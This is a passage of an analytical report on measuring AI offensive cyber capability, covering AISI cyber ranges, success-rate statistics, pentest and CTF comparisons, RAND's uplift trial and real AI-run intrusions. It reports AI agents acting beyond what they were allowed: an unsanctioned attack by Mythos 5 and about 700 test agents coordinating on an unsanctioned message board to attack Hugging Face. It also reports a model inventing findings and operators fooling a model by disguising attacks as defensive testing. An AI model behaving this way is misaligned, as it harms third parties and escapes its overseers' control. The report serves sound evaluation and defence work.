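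The share of steps completed overstates an AI's progress, because the later steps take longer. According to Bowley in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, Opus 4.6 completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%) in its best attempt, but these represent only about 6 of the 14 hours a person would need (43%). CAISI found a similar problem on a separate test that gives partial credit for each stage of attacking the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 scored 32% but did not reach the final stage, running code of its choice, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models reached it in 20.

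AISI's posts and the joint evaluation estimate that the range would take a human expert about 20 hours, while Bowley attributes an estimate of 14 hours to AISI. This difference is small relative to the speed of AI progress, since a trend that doubles every 4.7 months would go from 14 hours to 20 in about two and a half months. More important, both figures are estimates, so neither measures how often a human expert would complete the range or how many would give up.

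Bowley used the 14 hours to argue that a person would be cheaper. He estimated that one attempt by Mythos costs $880. Only three in ten attempts succeeded, so each success would cost about $2,900 or more, while an expert charging $125–190 an hour would cost $1,750–2,625. With the newer version's six completions and AISI's 20 hours, the same method gives about $1,500 for the model and $2,500–3,800 for the person, which reverses the conclusion. Bowley extrapolated the model's cost from Opus 4.6, and the comparison assumes that the expert always succeeds.

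AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). The first version of Mythos couldn't complete it, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, which demonstrates that ability on one simulated plant.

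### What ten attempts can show

Three completions in ten attempts don't mean that the true rate is 30%. A model with a true rate of 20% or 50% could easily produce the same result. A Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit reasonably well with what the evaluator saw. For an observed rate p in n attempts, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the formula gives:

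(0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%

With p = 0.6 it gives:

(0.792 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or about 31% to 83%

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos overlap between 31% and 60%. If the versions were equally good, their nine completions in 20 attempts would split at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time. The newer version may well be better, since it also completed Cooling Tower, but its extra completions of The Last Ones are weak evidence of that.

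Two models' intervals can overlap even when the difference between their results is unlikely to be luck. Kimi K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts, which gives an interval of about 2% to 40%. The best model completed it in seven of ten, which gives about 40% to 89%, so the two intervals just touch. But two equally good models would split eight completions at least that unevenly only about 2% of the time. Kimi K3 is probably worse at this range, as its average number of steps also suggests.

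Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten attempts, which is consistent with a true completion rate of up to 28%. An evaluator who treats the first completion as the moment a capability appears may therefore be reacting partly to luck. The average number of steps completed reduces this problem because it also reflects progress in failed attempts.

More attempts would settle most of these questions. An evaluator would need about 40 attempts per model to have a good chance of telling a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%. AISI paid roughly $85 for a full run with Opus 4.6, so 40 would cost about $3,400. Even with a more expensive model, the total would be small for a government.

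But even a thousand attempts would only give a precise completion rate for this particular network. The Wilson interval treats each attempt as a fresh try at the same problem, so it can't account for how the model would do on another company's network, with different flaws and a different route through them. AISI has published results for two ranges, and a model failed on one of them for reasons unrelated to that range's subject, which suggests that the choice of network matters a lot.

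Results on other ranges support a more cautious view. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) built an open set of ranges so that laboratories could repeat each other's tests. It found that leading AI systems could complete a fair share of realistic attack tasks, including getting into a network and spreading through it, but concluded that they could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. The study appeared in June, before GPT-6 Astra.

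### Networks with nobody defending them

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given access, but AISI could not say for sure how the model would do against well-defended ones.

A model in AISI's range starts with access already granted, which a red team would call a white card. This puts it at the point the port crew reached once the crane technician had answered.

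The range's builders also deliberately included an attack path. When a model gets stuck at step 18, its evaluator knows that a way forward exists, and the model can infer this too if it has recognized that it is in a test. A real network may have no such path, or only one that depends on an undiscovered flaw.

Because AISI's range has no defenders, it measures some parts of a skill profile less well than others. It can't be used to fill in the row for procedures, which covers stealth, in Homeland Security's table. An agent that tried every password on every machine could score as well as one that moved quietly. Trying the cancelled password that gave Heron away at the port would have used only a few tokens in the range.

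Real attacks can also take longer than the range. A full operation can take an expert weeks or months, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, a proposal for scoring whole attacks instead of single tasks. If the nine members of the port crew worked full time for five months, they spent about 7,200 hours, or 360 times AISI's estimate for the range. The gap in difficulty may be smaller than the gap in hours, because much of a real campaign is waiting, which requires almost no work from an agent.

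The twenty hours of expert work in The Last Ones fit well within the few weeks that RAND allows for an OC2 operation, so completing it doesn't require the staff or time of an OC3 syndicate. Completing it shows that the agent can link expert tasks together on an undefended network. This is still a task match, because the range doesn't test getting in, staying hidden or responding to defenders.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests of AI hacking must move beyond puzzles and passive targets to networks with active defenders. AISI agrees, and said in 2026 that it was developing such ranges, with live monitoring and real-time incident response. Its October 2026 posts cover biological models, best practice for developers, the security of its own tests and an incident in which Mythos 5 carried out an unsanctioned attack. They include no results from a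 defended range and no new scores by level or time horizon.

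## Trials with human participants

AISI estimates who could solve each task, whereas other researchers have tested people alongside AI. In some trials, agents and people attack the same targets, which tests for a task match. In others, all the participants are human but only half of them can use AI, which measures uplift.

### Ten professionals on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten security professionals and several AI agents test the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 machines on 12 subnets, seven open to the internet and five behind a private connection. The university scanned for known flaws every month and had strict rules on patching. Everyone started with a student's account.

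The professionals earned $2,000 each. Nine listed security certifications, and seven had found flaws in applications with from about 5,000 to more than 1.5 million users. One ran a penetration-testing firm, a business that breaks into clients' systems to find weaknesses, and another did security work for a defense contractor. They rated their own hacking skill at 6 to 8, where 10 meant a global expert. The researchers asked each professional to work for at least ten hours, and scored each agent on its first ten hours.

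The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS. It has a supervising model that divides up the work, other models that do the pieces in parallel, and a checking stage that tries to reproduce each flaw before submitting it. It had two configurations, one using OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout and the other using a mixture of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

For each valid finding, the researchers added a score for technical difficulty, T, to a weight for severity, W:

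score = Σ (Tᵢ + Wᵢ)

T depends on D, how hard the flaw is to detect, and E, how hard it is to exploit, both on a scale up to 10:

T = D + E, if the participant exploited the flaw

T = D − 0.2E, if the participant only confirmed that it was there

W is 8 for a critical flaw, 5 for high severity, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for an informative finding. ARTEMIS found a critical flaw in the department's name servers, with a D of 2 and an E of 8. Such a flaw scores 18 points if the participant exploits it and 8.4 otherwise.

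| Place | Participant | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 of 8 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 of 13 | 85.8 |
| 5–6 | Two professionals | 7 of 7 each | 68.4, 65.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| 8–10 | Three professionals | 4 of 4, 5 of 6, 6 of 6 | 53.0, 48.0, 39.0 |
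| 11 | Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| 12–13 | Two professionals | 3 of 4, 3 of 3 | 26.4, 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent (a research agent), Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

Three more agents found nothing. Two refused the task, and the third got stuck while exploring the network.

The scoring rule affects who won more than where the best agent ranked. On severity alone, the professional in fourth place would have come first. The best agent, ARTEMIS with mixed models, would have come second or third on severity, technical difficulty or the number of valid findings.

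GPT-5 came seventh, eleventh and fifteenth, depending on the software around it. The researchers also tested it on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, where it solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference they attributed to chance. On the live network, the same two combinations scored 53.2 and 19.4, a gap that an evaluator with only the Cybench scores would have missed.

### What each side missed

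The professionals submitted 71 findings, of which 69 were valid, and the two ARTEMIS configurations submitted 22, of which 15 were valid. In one false report, ARTEMIS claimed to have logged in with a default password because the server's reply began with the code for success. The reply was sending it back to the login page, which a person looking at a browser would have seen immediately.

Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control Windows machines through TinyPilot, a device for operating a computer remotely. ARTEMIS struggled with the graphical interface, reported some minor faults in the device's settings and moved on. In another case, working from a command line helped it. An old server used encryption so outdated that modern browsers refused to load its page, and the professionals gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS set their command-line tool to ignore the problem and got in.

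ARTEMIS could also follow several leads at once by running up to eight models in parallel. One strong professional noted a promising directory server but never went back to it, while ARTEMIS investigated it straight away. However, the best professionals were more likely to use a flaw to get further into the network, whereas ARTEMIS tended to report it and look for another. The port crew could not have carried out its five-month attack by just finding flaws and moving on.

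The researchers later gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed. It found all four at least once, which suggests that its main difficulty was identifying where to look. An attacker with some knowledge of the target might therefore find many more flaws with it.

The second-placed configuration cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The $18 an hour in the paper's abstract is for the GPT-5 configuration, which came seventh. Over a full 16-hour run, the second-placed configuration cost $944 and the GPT-5 configuration cost $291.

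The study had ten people and one scored run per configuration, too few for useful statistical tests. The winner had researched the network extensively before timing began. The second version of ARTEMIS may also have had an advantage, because the team designed it after studying how one of the strongest professionals had attacked the same network.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The rules also forbade phishing, so nobody could write to an employee as the port crew did. The trial is good evidence that in ten hours an agent can find flaws about as well as a strong professional, but it shows almost nothing about stealth.

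### Places in hacking contests

Hacking contests offer far more human competitors. Most give every team the same puzzles, award points for each one solved and break ties by speed. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in three contests. It came 25th of 368 active teams at ASIS CTF (one of the year's hardest), 49th of 474 at CorCTF and 43rd of 518 at snakeCTF. The researchers pasted the puzzles into ChatGPT or used Codex, and showed the model the error message if a solution failed.

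GPT-5 came 25th at ASIS, between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world. Finishing near them is less impressive than their rankings suggest, because both teams placed far below those rankings in this event. They may have had only a few members playing that weekend.

A percentile depends on which teams the researcher counts. Many teams register for a contest and never solve anything, and including them improves everyone else's percentile:

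| Contest | AI entrant | Place | Among teams that solved something | Among all registered teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans, March 2025 | CAI | 20th | Top 12.7% of 158 | Top 5.0% of 403 |
| Cyber Apocalypse, March 2025 | CAI | 859th | Top 21.5% of 3,994 | Top 10.6% of 8,129 |
| PicoCTF, March 2025 | Claude | 297th | Top 4.5% of 6,533 | Top 2.8% of 10,460 |
| ASIS CTF, 2025 | GPT-5 | 25th | Top 6.8% of 368 | Top 3.5% of 715 |

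The quality of the other teams matters even more. In March, Claude placed in the top 3% in PicoCTF, a contest for high school students. In April, Anthropic entered it in two elite contests, PlaidCTF and the qualifier for DEF CON's contest, and it solved nothing in either.

*STRIATUM-CTF*, an agent system, won a four-hour contest at Florida State University in November 2025. Only 22 teams solved anything, so first place put it in the top 4.5%, the same percentile as Claude's 297th place among active teams at PicoCTF. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) presents the win as evidence that such a system is feasible, but does not claim that it is better than human experts.

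Even the same agent's ranking can change greatly within a month. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe the first two contests in the table, where their organisation, Palisade Research, ran AI tracks. For AI vs. Humans, they picked cryptography and reverse engineering puzzles that an agent could solve without contacting another machine, and aimed for a difficulty at which AI would solve about half. In Cyber Apocalypse, about two thirds of the puzzles required contact with other machines, as an intrusion would. Palisade's own Claude-based agent, which wasn't designed for such contact, fell from 21st place in the first contest to 2,496th in the second.

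*CTFusion* (2026) reports similar results for older models entered in live contests. At CubeCTF in July 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came 90th with one agent framework and failed to place with another.

### Speed and the final ranking

Four agents each solved 19 of the 20 puzzles in AI vs. Humans, but they finished 20th, 21st, 30th and 33rd because faster teams ranked higher. The Anthropic researcher running Claude, which came 30th, started it 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have come 22nd if it had started on time, so the delay, rather than skill, accounts for eight places.

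An agent's rank also depends on when in the contest it is recorded. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) ranks CAI sixth overall after three hours. Its makers stopped it at that point, and it had slipped to 20th by the end. In a contest that Airbnb held for technology companies, Claude solved 13 of 30 puzzles in the first hour and rose to fourth. It solved two more over the next two days and finished 39th.

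In an industrial-control contest, CAI instead started slowly and later took the lead. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025), written by CAI's makers, reports that it had 2,900 points after two hours, when the leading human team had 7,300, and was ahead by 1,600 by the eighth hour. The slow start was partly due to short puzzles that needed a person to step in.

Comparisons of solving times have a similar problem. GPT-5 broke a signature scheme at ASIS in 35 minutes, while the fastest human team took 25 minutes and the median team almost six hours. But Reworr and colleagues timed the teams from the moment the puzzle appeared, so the six hours include any time a team spent asleep or on other puzzles.

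It is also hard to say how many people an AI entrant should count as. Anthropic ran several copies of Claude in AI vs. Humans, which let them work on different puzzles at the same time. A human team would need more members to do the same.

A university contest described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these problems. It used 17 new puzzles, and the researchers ran agents on them alongside the humans during the 24-hour contest. The best agent used $96.32 in model fees and scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, which would have earned second place. It was the best of 12 combinations of agent and model, though, so its score probably includes some luck. Some puzzles that were hard for people were easy for the agents, and vice versa, so a different mix of puzzles would have changed the overall rank.

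### When the human teams use AI

Contests are also becoming a worse human baseline because so many human competitors now use AI. In the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, AI agents had accounts on 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026). Fifteen teams solved every puzzle, up from three in 2025 and two in 2024. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* cautions that the contest's size and mix of puzzles had also changed.

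CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*, written by the organisers of another contest, reports that some 2026 entrants used agents that scanned ports and submitted wrong answers far faster than a person could. The organisers disqualified some of these entrants. An agent in the top 10% of a 2026 contest has thus beaten many teams that used agents themselves, so its percentile can't be compared directly with one from early 2025.

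Hack The Box, a training company that runs contests, tried to separate teams using AI agents from human-only teams in its NeuroGrid contest of November 2025. At least 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted some of the 36 puzzles. People supervised the agents, so the contest mainly compared people with AI to people without it. The teams also chose their own group, and those who chose AI may already have been more skilled.

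Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* says that teams with AI solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams, a figure the company reached by calculating a ratio for each puzzle and averaging the ratios. The report's other headline result, 27% for teams with AI against 16% for human-only teams, is an advantage of only 70%. It counts only teams that solved at least one puzzle, which excludes more than half of the human-only teams but only about a quarter of those with AI.

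The choice between a ratio and a difference can reverse a conclusion. AI teams solved 42.6% of very easy puzzles, and human-only teams solved 19.1%. On easy puzzles, the figures were 20.1% and 5.9%. From very easy to easy puzzles, the AI teams' advantage rose from about 2.2 times to 3.4 times as a ratio, but fell from 23.5 percentage points to 14.2 as a difference. Hack The Box concluded from ratios that AI helps most on medium puzzles, but a different measure might have put the peak elsewhere.

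The gap also narrowed among the best teams. In the top 5%, AI teams solved puzzles at 1.69 times the rate of human-only teams. The best human-only team solved all 36 puzzles, while the best AI team solved 32.

### RAND's randomised trial

To measure what AI adds, researchers have to decide which participants can use it. RAND ran a randomised trial of this kind for AISI to find out how much AI helps attackers below the expert level. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues published the results in May 2026 in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*.

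The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and had 157 participants. Some were novices and others were "technical participants", a group that included people with some background in security. Half got AI tools and half worked without them. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Participants worked on three end-to-end attack chains, each divided into a series of questions. The tasks involved operating on a network, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Participants had eight hours for the harder challenges.

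On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. RAND describes its uplift estimates for completing whole chains as generally statistically insignificant.

An example with invented group sizes shows how a gain of 18 points can fail to be significant. Suppose 50 novices had AI and 24 of them (48%) finished the chain, while 15 of another 50 (30%) finished without it. The 95% interval for the gain is:

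0.18 ± 1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52/50 + 0.30 × 0.70/50) = 0.18 ± 0.19

The true effect could be anything from a loss of one point to a gain of 37. It is even harder to tell whether novices gain more than technical participants, because that comparison includes the uncertainty in both groups. If the other 57 participants were technical and AI raised their completion rate from 60% to 65%, the difference between the two gains would be 13 points, plus or minus about 32.

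Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, though these differences were also insignificant. These comparisons exclude people who didn't finish, so they lose some of the benefit of random assignment. If AI helped slower novices finish when they would otherwise have given up, their times would lower the AI group's average speed and hide part of the improvement.

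Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer. Two in five of those, roughly 16 people, needed at least three follow-up messages. An attacker using a downloadable model without safeguards would lose less time to refusals, so the trial may underestimate how much AI would help such an attacker.

The near-zero gains on the harder chains are also difficult to interpret. Hardly anyone completed these chains with or without AI, so the results can't show that it was useless. Even if AI had taken someone from the first step of a chain to the second-to-last, the completion rate would still have been zero.

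These results were soon out of date. In June 2026, RAND reported giving the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and its human supervisor mostly dealt with frozen processes. One model also used progress that a different model had made earlier on a target, so not every solution started from scratch.

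The retest had no control group, so it is not a second uplift trial. Participants in the original trial used 2025 chatbots and had to carry out the instructions themselves, whereas in the retest Claude Code carried them out for its user. The original trial's small gains are therefore a poor guide to what a novice can do with an agent now.

### Why the gain depends on the person

A simple model shows why AI might help novices most. Suppose a person succeeds at a task with probability b, the AI would succeed with probability a, and either success is enough. If the two chances are independent, the gain from having the AI is:

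1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) − b = a(1 − b)

If a is 0.5, a novice who succeeds 10% of the time gains 45 percentage points, while a practitioner who succeeds 80% of the time gains only 10 because they have less room to improve.

But with a chatbot, the value of *a* also depends on the user. Tang and colleagues gave an AI assistant to 41 people in their university contest and read the 2,299 messages they exchanged with it. Participants with more expertise supplied better technical details and got more useful answers. Participants with less expertise often repeated the same request, hoping for a better answer, which the researchers call "answer shopping". On a hard task, the practitioner might have a *b* of 0.3 and an *a* of 0.5, and gain 35 points. A novice with a *b* of 0.02 and an *a* of 0.05 would gain about 5.

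Skill with AI is partly separate from skill at hacking. Some of Tang and colleagues' participants knew little about hacking but a lot about using AI, and they scored competitively. Others had moderate hacking knowledge but little experience with AI, and they solved few puzzles. All 41 participants had the AI assistant, so the study shows who used it well but not how much it helped. Tiers based only on hacking skill could rank these two groups in the wrong order when both have AI.

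The answer also depends on what researchers measure. In NeuroGrid, AI's advantage in puzzles solved shrank among the best teams, but its speed advantage grew from about 1.4 times overall to 4.1 times in the top 5%. For a ransomware crew that already succeeds often, working four times as fast could matter more than a higher success rate.

### A novice with AI and a practitioner

RAND's 18-point gain is the difference between novices with AI and novices without it. People sometimes summarise this sort of result as "AI turns novices into practitioners", but showing that would require novices with AI to do as well as practitioners without it.

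Suppose AI raises novices' completion rate from 10% to 28%, and practitioners complete the same chain 50% of the time without AI. The novices have nearly tripled their success rate but remain 22 percentage points behind. They would be further behind if the practitioners also used AI, as many now do.

A novice could match a practitioner's average through gains on the early steps and still be unable to finish an attack. In RAND's trial, novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people basic skills or the motivation to continue rather than improving every step equally.

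Participants in Tang and colleagues' study complained that the AI gave them flawed reasoning and code that didn't work. Practitioners are more likely than entry-level users to recognise these mistakes. Hack The Box calls entry-level users' higher output a "productivity illusion" because they may be unable to check what the AI tells them. The company sells security training, which gives it a reason to stress this point, but Tang and colleagues found similar problems with a different group.

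When an agent does all the work, the user's skill matters less on the tasks the agent can complete. A novice and an expert using Claude Code would both finish RAND's challenges, so results on the challenges can no longer be used to tell them apart. The two might still differ greatly when the agent gets stuck, or when a defender shuts it out and someone has to decide what to do next.

### Individuals and organisations

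The professionals on the university network worked separately for about ten hours each, much less time than RAND allows for even an OC2 operation. RAND's own trial concentrated on less skilled people and also tested them individually.

Contest teams have several members, but they come together for a few days to solve puzzles designed to be solvable. They don't have to build secret infrastructure or keep access to a network for months. Some members may work for criminal groups or intelligence services, but they compete without the rest of their organisation.

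A contest in the summer of 2026 came closer. Over three months, companies and researchers competed to find flaws in live networks belonging to banks, airlines, government agencies and other organisations. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai won using models from the Chinese developer Z.ai that anyone can download. Here the competitor was a company, and the contest lasted long enough for planning and persistence to matter. Tenzai's staff and software contributed to the win along with the models, so the result can't be used to grade the AI alone.

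A researcher can pay ten professionals $2,000 each to serve as a control group, but can't recruit one for the top tiers, which include state intelligence agencies such as the GRU.

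## What recorded AI-run intrusions show about tiers

Tests and trials have the network owner's permission, whereas reports of real intrusions cover organisations that had given none and could throw the attacker out. Most of these reports come from AI developers and cloud companies, which can examine the accounts and servers that attackers used. These reports are the closest thing to evidence about whole campaigns, but nobody controlled who attacked, how much the operators helped the AI or which attacks came to light.

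### The campaign Anthropic found in September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group, which it named GTG-1002, using Claude Code to break into other organisations. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group attacked roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Some news coverage counted all the targets as breaches. For example, CyberScoop reported in *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the group breached at least 30 organisations.

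Anthropic estimated from the volume and timing of requests that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. The AI surveyed the targets, found weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and decided when to move from surveying to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. In a shorter post published with the full report, Anthropic wrote that people made perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. In one example from the full report, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

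The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the post's claim that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. The corrected rate is roughly a thousandth of the original, though still too fast for any person to keep up with.

The 80–90% also depends on what counts as work. Before the campaign, the operators had to build a framework that split each attack into small tasks, passed them to the model and kept track of the results. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part and that people did it. Suppose the AI did work that would take people 850 hours, and the operators spent 150 hours supervising it. The AI's share is 85%. If building the framework took another 500 hours, the AI's share of the whole effort is:

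850 / (850 + 150 + 500) ≈ 57%

The operators can reuse the framework, so the AI's share would rise again with each new campaign.

The group relied overwhelmingly on free, open-source security tools and put its own engineering into connecting them to the model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper on national access to AI, reports that independent analysts found the novelty in the orchestration and the volume of work.

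The model made mistakes that a competent human colleague would rarely make. It often overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Rating the operators and the model separately

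Homeland Security's nine-row table allows separate ratings for the people and the model. Anthropic's account leaves some rows open, and the others need some judgement:

| Row | Operators | Model |
|---|---|---|
| General systems | At least limited: built a working attack framework | Limited: handled business networks and wrote its own attack code |
| Target's network | Minimal: began by entering a target | Minimal at first, up to moderate once inside |
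| Target's operations | Unknown | Minimal or limited: sorted stolen data by intelligence value |
| Hardware | Unknown | Does not apply: a rented service |
| Software | Limited to moderate: free tools in a custom framework | Limited: custom code, but no reported rootkits |
| Infrastructure | At least limited: set up servers for the attack | Moderate: created hidden remote access |
| Planning | Moderate to advanced: several chosen targets at once | Limited: planned within an operation, then waited for approval |
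| Procedures | At least limited: disguised the attack as defensive testing to fool the model | Unknown: no account of how many victims noticed |
| Persistence | Moderate: returned repeatedly and passed access to other teams | Moderate: kept track of its progress over several days |

The model does well on rows that describe technical work, while the operators supplied most of the planning. The advanced level of persistence requires round-the-clock activity, which neither the model nor the operators sustained. Klein said the group mostly worked from 9am to 6pm and took weekends off, although the model could have kept going.

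"State-sponsored" describes who employed the operators and is weak evidence of how good the model's work was. Klein based the attribution on the choice of targets and on similarities to the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups. He thought the work would have taken a team of about ten without the model. That is well beyond RAND's OC2, which one professional can manage, but a hundredth of the staff RAND describes for OC5.

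Anthropic later gave GTG-1002 the maximum of 100 on its risk score for people who misuse its models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared the group with 831 other accounts that the company had banned. GTG-1002 had used 30 distinct techniques and the median account 16, but several low-risk accounts had used more than 30. They thought the group stood out because of its human-built framework, which let the model link techniques into an operation.

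That contribution may soon matter less. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes free attack frameworks that give anyone who downloads them much of what GTG-1002 had to build.

### Results above the user's own tier

Amazon Web Services (AWS) documented the clearest case of a weak attacker getting strong results. Its *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group, probably motivated by money, who broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. The attacks ran from January 11 to February 18, averaging about 15 devices a day. Some devices belonged to the same organisation, so there were fewer victims than devices.

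AWS rated the components of this attacker's performance separately:

- **Skill:** low to medium, with a large boost from AI
- **Scale:** broad
- **Depth after breaking in:** shallow
- **Secrecy:** inadequate

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools. AWS thought that the number and variety of tools would normally point to a well-resourced development team. The attacker obtained the complete database of user credentials from several organisations, which is a serious result for any attacker.

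The attacker got in through weak passwords on devices that their owners had left exposed to the internet. When a target had installed its updates or closed the obvious routes, the attacker usually failed and moved on. In their own notes, the attacker described one victim's main systems as "well-protected". This attacker belongs in the bottom two tiers of the Defense Science Board's scale. AI let them attack far more targets than someone at that level normally could, but it did not make them able to beat a well-defended network.

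Other cases fit the same pattern to different degrees. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used a coding agent in 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month, demanding up to $500,000. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) also reported that someone with only basic coding skills was selling AI-written ransomware.

According to Anthropic, a lone French-speaking activist attacked 42 organisations connected with European politics in 2026 and got inside at least 14. The activist broke into at least four of the websites through a previously undocumented flaw, using code developed with Claude. Finding new flaws is a Tier III ability on the Defense Science Board's scale. But Anthropic doesn't say how skilled the activist was without AI, so the case is better evidence that AI lets one person do the work of several than that it lets a novice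 do the work of an expert.

A Chinese-speaking group's automated research produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* credits this to two undergraduates, whereas Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. The group validated some new flaws in its own laboratory, but the monthly figure counts possible ones.

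These discoveries partly outdate what Woodward and Rogoyski concluded before the September report, that AI helped attackers exploit existing gaps but did not yet give them access to networks with sound basic security. The undocumented flaw in the activist's case is at least a small exception, since a website's owner can't install a fix for a flaw that nobody knows about.

Anthropic went further, concluding that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation and that intent now separates states from criminals. Its own cases give some reason to doubt the second claim. A Russian espionage group compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests, including Ukrainian officials and drone makers. Reaching a particular person indirectly takes more planning than trying a list of websites to see which can be breached, so the planning row may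 still separate states from criminals.

Success rates can't replace that kind of detail. The activist got into 33% of the targets. If GTG-1002's "handful" was five, it got into about 17%, so a ranking by success rate would put one activist above a state-sponsored group. But the group attacked major companies and government agencies, which are probably harder targets, and Anthropic banned its accounts during the campaign.

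### Hundreds of agents at once

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes the volume of their communication. Their coordination was uneven, even though their numbers suggest a large state operation. Hugging Face found that the agents tried thousands of approaches at once and also repeated work they had already finished, Newsbeast's *Αδέξιο και πρόχειρο, αλλά ασταμάτητο* reports, so a planner can't treat 700 agents as equivalent to a staff of 700.

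### The dispute over the November 2025 report

Security specialists objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise for GTG-1002. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without these traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's computers, other organisations could not tell whether they were victims too. One consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". The news site BleepingComputer asked for technical details and got no answer, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database.

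Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that existing defenses could detect them. This fits Anthropic's description of the tools. It supports a low rating on the software row but isn't evidence against the claim that the AI did most of the work.

Jen Easterly, who used to run the US government's cybersecurity agency, raised a more damaging objection. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had actually sped up, how often people had to step in or how reliable the results were. Those facts are needed to work out how much the operators contributed and how much the model did.

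In reply, Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and laboratories that have information-sharing agreements with it. He also agreed that the campaign was not fully automatic. The private sharing helps the recipients but leaves everyone else unable to check the 80–90% figure. Publishing the indicators might have done little for detection anyway. AWS published the addresses its attacker used, but warned that indicators are of limited use when an attacker relies on tools that legitimate testers also use.

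Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American company's model, where it was likely to be detected, when it could have built its own. She suggested that the group may have wanted to be seen. If so, GTG-1002 is weak evidence of how Chinese state hackers use AI when they want to stay hidden.

### How detection shapes the record

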